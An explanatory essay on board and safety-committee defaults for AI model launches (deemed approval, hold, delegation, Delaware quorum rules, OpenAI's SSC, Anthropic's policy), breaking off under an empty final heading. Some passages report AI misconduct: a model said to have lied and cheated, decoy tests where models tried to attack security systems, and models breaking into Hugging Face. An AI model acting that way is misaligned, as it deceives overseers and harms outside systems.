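# When an AI company's board does not act on a model launch: deemed approval, deemed rejection and delegation

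## When a launch needs the board and the board does not answer

At some AI companies, the board of directors or one of its committees has a say over the release of new models. Most directors are part-time and have other jobs. They may not decide before a planned launch because no meeting is scheduled in time, because they disagree, or occasionally because nobody told them about the launch. A company that gives its board a say therefore has to settle in advance what happens if the board has not decided by the planned date. Legislators and regulators have faced the same problem in other settings, from mergers to drug licences. They often set a default outcome, which is what happens to a pending request if the deciding body does not act by the deadline.

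### Launches and the people who decide on them

A company launches a new model when it gives people outside the company access to it, and it rarely gives everyone access at once. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a limited set of organisations got it first. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

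A change to a model that is already on the market can also count as a launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, as well as significant changes to how existing models are deployed. Examples include letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which anyone can then copy. The framework also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. These terms come from the April 2025 version, which the company was rewriting by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

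Management normally decides whether to launch a model. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety experts reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had missed the company's safety bar (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but argued that a company with strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market should not be the one to judge whether that model is safe enough to release. Giving directors a say addresses that worry only partly at best, because they belong to the same company.

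### Approval, veto and delay

An approval right means that a launch may not proceed without the holder's consent, so a board that holds one blocks the launch by staying silent. A veto right is a power to stop a launch that would otherwise proceed, and if the board doesn't use it, the model is released. The two rights are hard to tell apart when the board answers, because under either one the launch goes ahead if the board says yes and stops if it says no. A company that grants its board one of these rights therefore also chooses what happens when the board is silent, even if its rules don't mention silence.

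OpenAI's December 2023 guidelines gave the board a veto. It could hold back a model even if leadership had deemed it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). If the directors did nothing, leadership's judgment stood.

When a board has the right to delay a launch, the effect of its silence depends on whether that right has already been used. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the authority of the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), now a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. Until somebody uses such a right, it works like a veto, and the launch goes ahead if the board is silent. Once somebody has used it, the launch waits until someone judges that the company has addressed the concerns. If the directors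 have to make that judgment and don't respond, the model stays unreleased.

A veto right is also worth little without notice. A waiting period, meaning a fixed time after notice during which the notifying party may not act, gives the directors a chance to use it. If the directors stay silent through a ten-day waiting period, the launch can go ahead, just as it could under an approval right that counts ten days of silence as consent. Under the approval right, however, the company can claim that the directors approved the launch, whereas under the veto right the record shows only that they did not object. This difference may matter a good deal if the launch goes wrong and people ask who was responsible.

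### Why a board is silent

If a board has not answered by the launch date, an outsider sees only that the minutes contain no decision. The silence can have different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

A board may not answer because its directors have never heard of the launch. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a 2024 podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. "The board was not informed in advance about that," she said, as quoted by the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reported the remark as part of a wider complaint that the chief executive, Sam Altman, withheld information from directors. This is one participant's account of a bitter dispute, and the launch was fairly quiet. Still, it shows that a deadline does not help when the request never reaches the directors. If silence counts as consent, management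 could even obtain approval by not telling them. The rules on what starts, pauses and restarts the deadline can prevent this. If the deadline starts to run only when the directors have received a complete file, it cannot expire before they know about the launch.

Most people probably picture directors who have the file and do not reply. They may be travelling, overloaded or still reading. A deadline helps here, but it has drawbacks. *Deadlines in administrative law* (Gersen) found that the deadlines the US Congress sets for federal agencies speed them up only modestly. Deadlines can also lower the quality of decisions, and they pull staff and money away from work that has no deadline. Agencies are not boards, but a part-time director has even less slack than an agency. Requests can also arrive in quick succession. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*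 (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it within weeks with two more models, Sol and Luna, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. A board with a say over each of these launches would have had little time between files.

When a board's vote on a launch is tied, the directors have responded but are evenly split, so reminders will not resolve the tie. The company needs either a tie-break or a rule on whether a tie counts as approval or rejection.

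A board may also be unable to act because it lacks a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a valid decision. Without a quorum, the directors who attend cannot decide anything, even if they all agree. Recusal, where a director steps aside because of a conflict of interest, can make a tie possible by leaving an even number of votes, and it can also leave too few directors for a quorum. If the conflict is lasting, waiting does not help, and the request can proceed only with a substitute or through a smaller body that has its own authority.

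The most awkward reason for a board's failure to answer is that directors are staying silent on purpose. Directors who dislike a launch can block it by doing nothing if silence counts as rejection, and they never have to give a reason that somebody could test. If silence counts as approval, directors who have doubts but would rather not fight the chief executive can let the deadline pass and keep their names off the decision. A company can make this less comfortable by recording which directors received the file and which replied, although a record does not force anyone to decide.

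### Seven directors and a launch on day 10

Suppose a company has seven directors and its board must approve a launch. Four directors make a quorum, and approval takes four votes. On day 0, management gives the board a complete safety file with the test results, an account of the safeguards and a request for approval. The launch is scheduled for day 10, but when that day arrives the board has not decided.

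| Default outcome | What it means | Day 10 | After day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | Silence until the deadline counts as consent | The model goes out | Directors who object must act against a model that is already public |
| Deemed rejection | Silence until the deadline counts as refusal | The request lapses and the model stays in | Management must make a new request, with a new day 0 |
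| Hold | The launch stays blocked and the request stays pending until someone decides | The model stays in | The board can approve on day 11 or day 60, on the same file |
| Standing delegation | A chair, committee or officer uses authority that the board gave in advance | The request passes to the delegate | The delegate approves or refuses |
| Dropping silent members | Only the directors who replied count | The result depends on the replies | If nobody replied, the company needs another default |

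Deemed rejection and a hold look the same on day 10 but differ later. During a long hold, engineers may keep changing the model and outsiders may publish new ways around its safeguards, while the request still rests on tests from before day 0. Under deemed rejection, the request lapses and management has to put together a current file. This means more work and a new wait, even if nothing has changed and the only problem was a director on holiday.

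Standing delegation is the only one of the five that gives the decision to someone who can read the file. But the delegate, like the board, may not answer. And if the delegate is the chief executive who asked for the launch, the board's approval right more or less disappears.

The practice of leaving silent members out of the vote count comes from syndicated loans, in which several lenders jointly finance one borrower and vote on changes to the terms. Under a "snooze, you lose" clause, as the law firm Clifford Chance (2022) defines it, the parties may disregard a lender that has not voted within a reasonable period. One sample in Law Insider's *Non-Responding Lender ("Snooze you lose") Sample Clauses* sets the limit at ten business days. Suppose a change needs consent from two thirds of the loan by value, and lenders with 50% vote yes, lenders with 20% vote no, and the remaining 30% do not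 vote. The change fails if all lenders are counted, but it passes if the silent ones are excluded, because the yes votes are then 50 out of 70, or about 71%.

Law Insider notes that some contracts treat silence as consent and others as refusal, while the Liberty Global loan agreements in its *Common use of Snooze/Lose Clause in Contracts* leave the silent creditor out when the parties work out whether a group has agreed. The effect can surprise people, as when European lenders complained in August 2023 of being "dragged" into later repayment dates that they had never expressly accepted (Reorg, 2023).

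Applied to the seven directors, such a clause could let very few of them decide on a launch. If three directors reply in favour and four say nothing, the launch fails with three of the four votes it needs. If the four are left out of the count, it passes by three to nil, unless the quorum rule still prevents it. If only one director replies, that director decides for the whole company. The analogy with lenders is also rather weak. A lender that doesn't respond to a vote mostly puts its own money at risk, whereas the risk of a bad launch falls largely on people who have no vote on the board.

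### What stays as it is during a hold

With an AI model, it is often unclear how a hold or a deemed rejection would keep things as they are, because the model may already be in use.

A model awaiting the board's approval may already be in use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and other controls, and then restored limited access. If the board of the seven-director company had not answered a request to launch a model like that, customers would be waiting while the model ran on the company's own systems. Some of the danger does not depend on customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) separates misuse by malicious people from unauthorised actions by the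 model itself, and notes that the second risk applies to internal development as well as to external deployment.

Companies also do not always wait for outside scrutiny before using a model internally. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one answer was that external evaluations of a few named dangers had come before broad internal deployment, and another was that the external tests had finished only afterwards. Permission for internal use can also be separate from permission to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a model whose remaining risk is acceptable may get approval for continued development and internal use, and may be deployed. A block on deployment alone would not stop the internal use. Similarly, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but, as Jackson noted, planned to keep building later versions from the same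 base model.

If the public already has an older version, holding back the new one keeps people on the old one. Whether that is the cautious choice depends on which model behaves worse, and test results can conflict. OpenAI set up decoy targets to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute, which Jackson quotes, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If the board had not answered the request to launch Astra, customers would have been left with the worse-behaved model by OpenAI's measure, but protected from one by the institute's. Astra was also much better at developing working attacks, so it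 could have done more damage even if it misbehaved less often.

When a model is already public, the board's silence can keep it available. If new evidence of danger turns up on day 30 and the directors cannot agree on whether to withdraw the model, it comes down only if the board gave an expiring approval, one that ends on a set date or event unless the board renews it. A default for the seven directors therefore has to specify not only whether the launch goes ahead on day 10, but also whether employees keep their access that day, whether outside testers who received the model early keep theirs, and whether training of the next version continues.

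## What company law makes of a board that does not act

If the company with seven directors never wrote down a default, the law of the state where it incorporated supplies part of one. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the for-profit company it controls are both incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* sets the rules on how boards decide. The legislature amended that law again in 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to only three sections, none of them about board votes.

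### A vote at a meeting, or every signature

A Delaware board can decide by a vote at a meeting or by consent without one. Section 141(b) normally requires a quorum of more than half of the total number of directors at a meeting. A company can raise that number in its certificate of incorporation (its founding document) or its bylaws (its internal rules), and the bylaws can usually lower it to as little as one third of the total. A proposal passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it, unless the company requires a larger vote. Section 141(f) lets the directors decide without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing or electronically.

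Under the ordinary rules, four of seven directors can hold a meeting, and three of those four can approve a launch. The company in the example requires four votes, which the law permits. If management seeks approval by email instead, all seven directors must agree. Six yes replies are not enough, because section 141 does not count the seventh director's missing reply as a vote.

Directors who attend but abstain make approval harder, since they count among those present. If six directors attend, a majority is four, so under the ordinary rules a proposal to launch fails if three vote in favour and three abstain. If two of the abstainers had been absent, the same three votes would have been enough.

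A lone director cannot avoid the quorum requirement by signing for the board. In 2016 George Farley was the last remaining director of Applied Energetics, a small defence company with three board seats. He signed documents as the board's sole member, granting himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. Two law firms wrote opinions supporting the share issues. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, ruled in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020) that Farley had no authority to do any of this. One director cannot form a quorum on a board with three seats, and written consent is valid only if enough directors sign to make a quorum at a meeting.

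The ruling also confirms that the ordinary quorum depends on the number of seats, including empty ones. If three of the seven directors resigned, the quorum would stay at four and all four remaining directors would have to attend. Under section 223 of the Delaware Code, they could fill the vacancies even without a quorum. That power doesn't help when directors are travelling or recused, because their seats aren't vacant.

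Travel is a poor excuse for missing a meeting, because Section 141(i) lets directors meet by telephone or video as long as everyone can hear everyone else. They can't send a proxy because, as Laster notes, the other directors are entitled to each colleague's own judgment. For the same reason, a court can undo what a board decided at a meeting that some directors weren't told about. Directors who had notice and stayed away have much weaker grounds for complaint.

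Directors can be given notice without having read the file. Under section 116 of the Delaware Code, an electronic message normally counts as delivered once it reaches a system the recipient has designated for such messages and can retrieve it from, even if nobody is aware of it. A company that wants its ten days to start when directors confirm receipt must write that into its own rules.

### How the rules reach the OpenAI Foundation

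The OpenAI Foundation has no shares, so it is a nonstock corporation under Delaware law. Section 141(j) applies the board rules to nonstock corporations too, unless the certificate provides otherwise, and lets the certificate set a quorum below one third of the board. Section 114 applies many of the law's other provisions, replacing "stockholders" with "members".

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry, contains the nonprofit's 2015 certificate and its January 2016 bylaws, which it may have replaced since. The certificate sets no special quorum. The bylaws set the quorum at a majority of the directors then in office, so empty seats are not counted. If three of seven seats were empty, three directors could hold a meeting, whereas the ordinary rule would require four. The president or any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours'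 electronic notice. Two directors could therefore have put a launch on the agenda well within ten days, though they could not have made the others attend.

A board can have barely enough available directors for a quorum. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it had six members, and Greg Brockman was not part of the meeting, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). The four directors other than Altman and Brockman were exactly enough for a quorum. If one of them had been unavailable, the other three would have needed Altman or Brockman to attend.

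### Two directors recused and two out of reach

Suppose that on day 10 two of the seven directors have stepped aside because they own shares in a business that is launching the model jointly with the company. Two more are unreachable. The remaining three want to approve the launch, but they are one short of a quorum if no one else attends. Acting by written consent would be even harder, since all seven directors would have to sign, including the two who stepped aside.

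A recused director can help the board reach a quorum by attending the meeting. Under section 144(d)(1), directors with an interest in a transaction may count toward the quorum at the meeting that authorises it. Linklaters' *Delaware Enacts Additional 2025 Delaware Corporate Law and Alternative Entity Statute Amendments* (2025) recounts that the legislature rewrote much of section 144 in March 2025 and added new protections for such transactions. The current text keeps this quorum rule, which OpenAI's 2016 bylaws also contain.

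Section 144 concerns dealings with directors, officers or businesses in which they have a stake. If a director steps aside from a launch for some other reason, the case for counting that director rests on section 141(b). That section refers simply to the directors present, so a director who stays in the meeting probably counts, as under section 144.

| Who attends | Quorum | Approval under the ordinary rule | Approval under the company's four-vote rule |
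|---|---|---|---|
| The three remaining directors | No, three of the four needed | Impossible | Impossible |
| The three and one recused director | Yes | All three must vote yes | Impossible, as only three can vote |
| The three and both recused directors | Yes | All three must vote yes | Impossible, as only three can vote |
| The three and one director who was unreachable | Yes | Any three of the four | All four must vote yes |
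| The three alone, after the bylaws lowered the quorum to one third | Yes, as three is now enough | Any two of the three | Impossible |

The four-vote rule seems a modest safeguard when everyone is available, but here it blocks the launch until one of the missing directors turns up, even if the three who have read the file all support it. The lower quorum makes approval too easy, because under the ordinary rule two of the seven directors could approve a launch.

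The joint launch must also withstand a challenge based on the two directors' shareholdings. Under section 144(a)(1), one way to protect it is for a majority of the disinterested directors "then serving" to approve it in good faith and with care, after full disclosure. Five of the seven directors are disinterested, including the two who cannot be reached, so the votes of the other three are just enough. The older wording, in the Delaware Code's *Interested directors; quorum*, lacked "then serving" and left more room to argue about whether absent directors counted. If four of the seven had a conflict, this route would need a committee of at least two disinterested directors.

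Both versions accept the votes of disinterested directors "even though the disinterested directors be less than a quorum", but the three still need a fourth person at the meeting. This is because section 144(d)(6) leaves anyone free to argue that the company did not properly authorise the act under the statute or its own bylaws.

### A committee that splits two to two

The board could have prepared for absences by giving launch decisions to a committee. Section 141(c) allows a committee to have as few as one director, and the board can give the committee most of the board's powers. A majority of the committee's current members is normally a quorum. If the three reachable directors had been the launch committee, any two could have met and approved the launch.

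The board can also name alternates to replace absent or disqualified committee members. If it hasn't, the bylaws may let the members who attend and are free to vote unanimously appoint another director for that meeting, even if they are too few for a quorum.

None of this settles a disagreement. If all four members of a committee attend and split two to two on a launch, a motion to approve it fails because it needs three votes, and a motion to reject it would fail for the same reason. The committee has not acted, and the tie blocks the launch only if the committee holds an approval right.

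Attendance can change the result. The quorum for four members is three, so if one opponent misses the meeting, the launch passes by two votes to one. If both opponents stay away, there is no quorum and the two supporters cannot approve the launch. To cope with holidays and illness, a company might lower the quorum to two, which the law allows for a committee of four. The two supporters could then approve the launch even if both opponents stayed away.

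Alternates cannot break the tie, because no committee member is absent or disqualified. Section 141(d) allows a director to have more than one vote, but only if the certificate of incorporation provides for it, so the committee cannot give its chair an extra vote when a tie arises. The full board could add a fifth member to the committee or, unless another rule reserves the launch to the committee, decide the matter itself, but it would have to be able to meet and agree.

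### Emergencies and deadlocks

Section 110 of Delaware's General Corporation Law relaxes the rules for board meetings during attacks, nuclear disasters, catastrophes such as pandemics, and similar emergencies. Emergency bylaws can let whichever directors attend form a quorum. Unless those bylaws provide otherwise, the company need only notify the directors it can feasibly reach. A rival's launch date is clearly not such an emergency. A very large cyberattack might be, and a company could then want to release a defensive model quickly.

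Under section 110, if there are too few directors for a quorum in an emergency, the officers present count as directors, in order of rank, unless emergency bylaws provide otherwise. The executives who asked for the launch could therefore vote on it. A board can prevent this by adopting emergency bylaws beforehand that name other people or keep officers out of launch decisions.

A court can step in when directors are deadlocked, but it is unlikely to do so in time for a launch. Under section 226 of the Delaware Code, a stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian to keep the business running. The directors must be so divided that the board cannot get the vote it needs, the division must be causing or threatening irreparable injury to the business, and the stockholders must be unable to end it. The law firm Morris James describes a ruling that the applicant must meet these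 conditions before the court can appoint anyone. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver* reports that the court refused in a 2022 case because the conditions were unmet. Directors who are merely on holiday are not divided, and a few weeks' delay to a product would often be hard to present as irreparable injury.

The fight over TransPerfect Global shows how long a court can take to resolve a deadlock. One of its owners, Elting, asked for an interim custodian and had to show an urgent need to protect the company. The court declined, as *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) reports. After a six-day trial, the court found the owners hopelessly deadlocked in August 2015. In July 2016 it appointed a custodian to sell the company, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe and Shawe v. Elting*.

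At a nonprofit, a member would make the application, and for a charity the applicant must also send a copy to Delaware's Attorney General. OpenAI's early documents make it hard to tell who could apply. The 2016 bylaws make the directors the members, so a tie on the board would also be a tie among the members, but the 2015 certificate provides that the corporation has no members.

### Why the launch may go ahead anyway

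A board's failure to act blocks a launch only if the launch needed a board decision. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so officers can run it day to day. Under section 142, the bylaws or board resolutions set the officers' duties. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, for example, gave the president general control of the business, subject to the board. A chief executive with similar powers can normally release a product without asking the directors, and the statute has no special rule for AI models.

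A board's silence blocks a launch only if the certificate, the bylaws, a board resolution or a contract already reserves the decision to the board or a committee. At OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for a contract that gives the SSC an effective approval right over safety and security matters. A board can usually repeal its own resolution by an ordinary vote, but changing a contract may require the other party's agreement.

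If officers ignore a reservation and launch the model, the company may still be able to approve the launch afterwards. In Farley's case, Laster held that a court can validate an act that the company had the power to take but that nobody had properly authorised. That case was about shares and pay, which the court could still cancel or confirm years later, but nobody can retrieve a model's weights once outsiders have copied them.

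### Agreeing in advance that silence means yes

A rule adopted by the seven directors that ten days of silence count as the board's approval would, taken literally, conflict with section 141. Under that section, a board acts by a vote at a meeting or by the consent of every director, and bylaws cannot override the statute.

The directors can get nearly the same result by voting in advance. At a meeting with a quorum, they could resolve that the chief executive may release a model if the directors have had the complete safety file for ten days, the model has met stated test limits, and no director has objected. The board decides when it adopts that resolution, and its later silence is only a condition of the chief executive's authority, like the test results. The resolution replaces the board's approval right with a veto right and a waiting period, and the minutes should describe it that way.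 This view rests on the general terms of sections 141 and 142, not on a ruling about product launches.

Section 141(f) contains a smaller version of the same idea. A director can sign a consent that takes effect at a later time or on a later event, up to 60 days ahead. All seven directors could sign on day 0 and make their consent depend on a clean report from outside testers by day 9. Any of them could withdraw before the consent took effect, and the signature of anyone who had left the board by then would not count. This needs all seven signatures, so it helps a board that expects to be busy next week but not one with a member who never replies. Section 141(b) sets no similar time limit for a resolution that the board passes at a meeting.

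Directors remain responsible for a resolution they pass in advance. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers or experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. A board that sets clear test limits and receives the results has a fair claim to that protection. If it had approved every future model regardless of what the model could do, it would have little to support that claim. The OpenAI Foundation's directors also owe duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law and must act in support of the foundation's mission, as the California Attorney General's memorandum records.

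The board can normally repeal the resolution, but repeal also requires a quorum. If four of the seven directors became unreachable, the other three could not withdraw the chief executive's authority, and the company could keep launching models under a permission that most of the board might no longer support. A resolution with an end date, or one that any single director can suspend, avoids this.

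If management has released several models after hearing nothing from the board, the company might also argue that silence has become its customary way of approving launches. Delaware courts accept that practice can amend bylaws, but Laster required clear proof of a definite and uniform custom that had lasted long enough for stockholders to know about it and accept it. Farley's first few weeks alone on the board were not nearly enough. In an older case that the ruling cites, the judge could not see how complete inaction by directors and stockholders could establish a custom.

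A promise to an outsider is harder to undo than a board resolution. If the company agrees with an investor that each model will be released after ten days of board silence, later directors might object that the contract takes away their power to manage the company under section 141(a). The Delaware Supreme Court dealt with a similar objection on 20 January 2026, in a case about an agreement between the public company Moelis & Company and its founder. The trial court had struck down parts of the agreement for interfering with the board's management, but the Supreme Court reversed, holding that any conflict with section 141(a) made those parts voidable, not void (Stark, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case*).

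According to O'Connell and Lagoumis's *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (2026), a company can ratify a voidable act later, and a challenger who waits too long can lose the right to attack it, but neither is true of a void act. The challenge to Moelis failed because it came too late. The court never decided whether the terms were valid, and the legislature had already responded to the trial court's ruling, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026). The decision therefore does not establish that a board may promise an investor deemed approval, but it does mean that anyone who objects to such a promise would be wise to sue soon after the company makes it rather than wait for a launch they dislike.

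## What AI companies' published rules say about silence

The main safety rules of OpenAI and Anthropic set no deadline for directors to decide on a launch and contain no rule for what happens if they don't decide. Readers have to infer the default from the kind of power the directors hold. Anthropic's rules are fairly clear about that power, but OpenAI's documents describe it in several ways that lead to opposite results when the directors are silent.

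### Four descriptions of one committee's power

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its four-member Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would become an independent committee of the board. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for "major model releases". OpenAI did not define "major", so a smaller launch could perhaps go ahead without the committee hearing of it.

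In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated mission besides profit. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object, on terms set out in a memorandum of understanding. Two items in the memorandum describe the SSC's power over launches, as do the 2024 announcement and the *Preparedness Framework*. None of these four descriptions covers silence, so the last column of the table is inferred.

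| Text | Power | If the committee or board is silent on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 announcement | Delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns | The launch goes ahead |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | The SSC can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision | The launch goes ahead |
| California Attorney General's memorandum, item 11 | Require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds | The launch goes ahead |
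| California Attorney General's memorandum, item 9 | An "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | The launch waits, if this is a true approval right |

The memorandum does not define "effective". It could mean that the company needs the committee's consent before it launches a model, or that the committee controls launches in practice because it can halt them. On the second reading, a launch goes ahead if the committee is silent. The first reading is probably better, because item 11 already contains the power to halt and item 9 would add little if it meant the same thing. But item 9 describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the practice OpenAI had announced in 2024 was a power to delay.

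Two documents could settle the point, but neither was public as of September 2026. One is the contract between the foundation and the company, which creates the approval right. The other is the written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the foundation's directors unanimously set out what the SSC may do. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, asked OpenAI to publish the consent and the relevant wording of the contract. It also pointed out that OpenAI has never explained which of its actions count as "relating to safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether every launch is covered. The memorandum entitles California's Attorney General to a copy of the contract and of any material amendment.

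### Clear rules for other decisions

The memorandum has precise rules on consent and timing for matters other than launches. Item 7 requires the foundation's "prior written approval" for six actions, including changing the company's mission and selling material assets. Releasing a model is not one of them. If the foundation doesn't answer, the company can't go ahead with any of the six.

The foundation must notify the Attorney General in writing at least 21 days before it consents to a few very large decisions, such as a change of control. Under the memorandum, a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as filed on the next business day, and a notice that lacks required information does not count as filed. The foundation does not need the Attorney General's consent for these decisions, so it may proceed if the office stays silent for 21 days.

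If the company and the foundation cannot agree on the staff and resources the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. The memorandum has no comparable rule for the SSC's launch decisions, and it sets no deadline, quorum or tie-break for the committee.

Delaware's ordinary rules on quorums and tied votes fill part of this gap, but what happens if the SSC is tied or silent still depends on what "effective" means.

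Directors may stay silent because they don't know about a launch, and the memorandum helps with this. The SSC's chair may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the board regularly gets, along with anything else the board receives on AI safety and security. The chair should therefore know about any launch that the board has discussed. But nothing in the memorandum lets the chair decide for the committee or cast a second vote.

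The chair must also sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter was still the only such director in September 2026, although OpenAI had until late October to add another. If Kolter had been unavailable for a vote that month, every remaining SSC member would also have been a director of the company that wanted to launch the model.

### A framework that predates the memorandum

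OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an explicit rule on inaction by the company's own advisers. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal experts who review test results, cannot "filibuster" a launch. If the group does not make a recommendation, leadership can decide without one. The group's chair makes any final decision the group needs, which resolves ties. The framework also has a fast track for risks that develop quickly.

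The framework has no such detail for the SSC. The committee gets "visibility into processes". Leadership makes the decision, which stands unless the board reverses it, as it may "where necessary". This is at most a veto right, and an awkward one, since the board might not use it until after the launch.

The framework is six months older than the memorandum. Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for leaving the framework unchanged after the restructuring, so that it still omits the SSC's power to stop a deployment. If the two conflict, the memorandum should presumably prevail, because OpenAI agreed to it later and with a state official, whereas the framework is a company policy. But someone at OpenAI could launch a model without waiting for the committee and still comply with the framework. OpenAI was still using the framework to assess GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026, according to its report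 *Path to Astra*.

The newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, adds little about silence. OpenAI described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document refers readers back to it for details of who decides on deployment. Material changes to the new framework go to the SSC "for oversight". The company must publish its reasons within 30 days of making such a change, but the framework sets no deadline for the committee to respond and does not expressly give it a vote.

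The new framework also involves the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. Its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes, but the framework does not give them a vote on individual launches either, so their silence would not block one.

OpenAI has published a default for when staff cannot decide in time, though it applies far below board level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

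The work therefore stops when there is doubt, as it would under a hold. But as OpenAI describes it, the teams that receive the page must also pause the activity, so it might continue if nobody answers. A board rule could have the same weakness if it required a director to order the hold. It would be safer to make the release impossible until someone records the board's approval.

### What the chair said in court

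The best public evidence of what the SSC does in practice is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He also said that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

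The two formal requests fit a veto right, because the committee had to object to delay those models. The other delays fit an approval right better, because a request for more data would not have delayed a launch if the company had treated an unfinished review as consent. Management seems to have waited for the final review, perhaps because it had to or because launching before the committee's questions were answered would have looked bad.

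In all these cases, though, the committee had responded, if only with a question. In the quoted testimony, Kolter describes no case in which members failed to reply, split evenly or lacked a quorum, and he does not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. His testimony shows that an attentive committee can slow a launch, but a board's default matters most when no one is paying attention.

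### Part-time members without their own staff

After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain questioned whether the SSC could oversee OpenAI properly. All the committee's members are part-time directors. The campaign found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of OpenAI, although it had hired people to make grants. The campaign also could not tell whether anyone had informed the committee of the security failures that led up to the break-in.

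Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the same trial that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research, and described it as a "grantmaking organization". In Taylor's account, the company is the part of OpenAI that does the research and "ensures safety". That division of labour is reasonable for research but less reassuring for oversight, because the committee then relies on the people whose work it is supposed to check.

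OpenAI promised in 2024 that the SSC would have regular contact with the company's safety and security teams. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must give the foundation the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The foundation could presumably use this right to get analysts for the committee, but they would be company employees unless the foundation hired its own.

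The staff shortage matters more if the committee's silence lets a launch go ahead than if it blocks one. Suppose the committee receives three safety files in a month and has time to read one. If launches need its approval, two models wait, and the company has a strong reason to lend the committee more people. If launches go ahead unless it objects, two models are released without anyone on the committee having read their files, and the shortage doesn't delay the company at all. The campaign's criticism is therefore much more serious if the "effective approval right" is really a veto.

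### Anthropic's ordinary route

Anthropic's rules centre on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months and which covers all of its public models and some that only its staff use. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, internal experts draft the report and collect comments on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and make the final decision on any deployment that follows from it.

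They share the report and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have approved the report. The Trust is a body of trustees that elects directors to Anthropic's board. The policy requires them to share the report "promptly" but does not specify a number of days.

If the seven directors from the earlier example sat on Anthropic's board, their silence on day 10 would have no effect on this route. They would not have a veto right with a waiting period, because the policy provides no time for objections between the executives' decision and the launch. The directors could still intervene using a board's general powers under company law, but they would have to organise a meeting and vote, possibly after the model was public.

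The policy requires both executives to decide and has no tie-break, so if the officer refused to approve the report or did not answer, the report would presumably stay unapproved.

### When Anthropic's board and trust must both say yes

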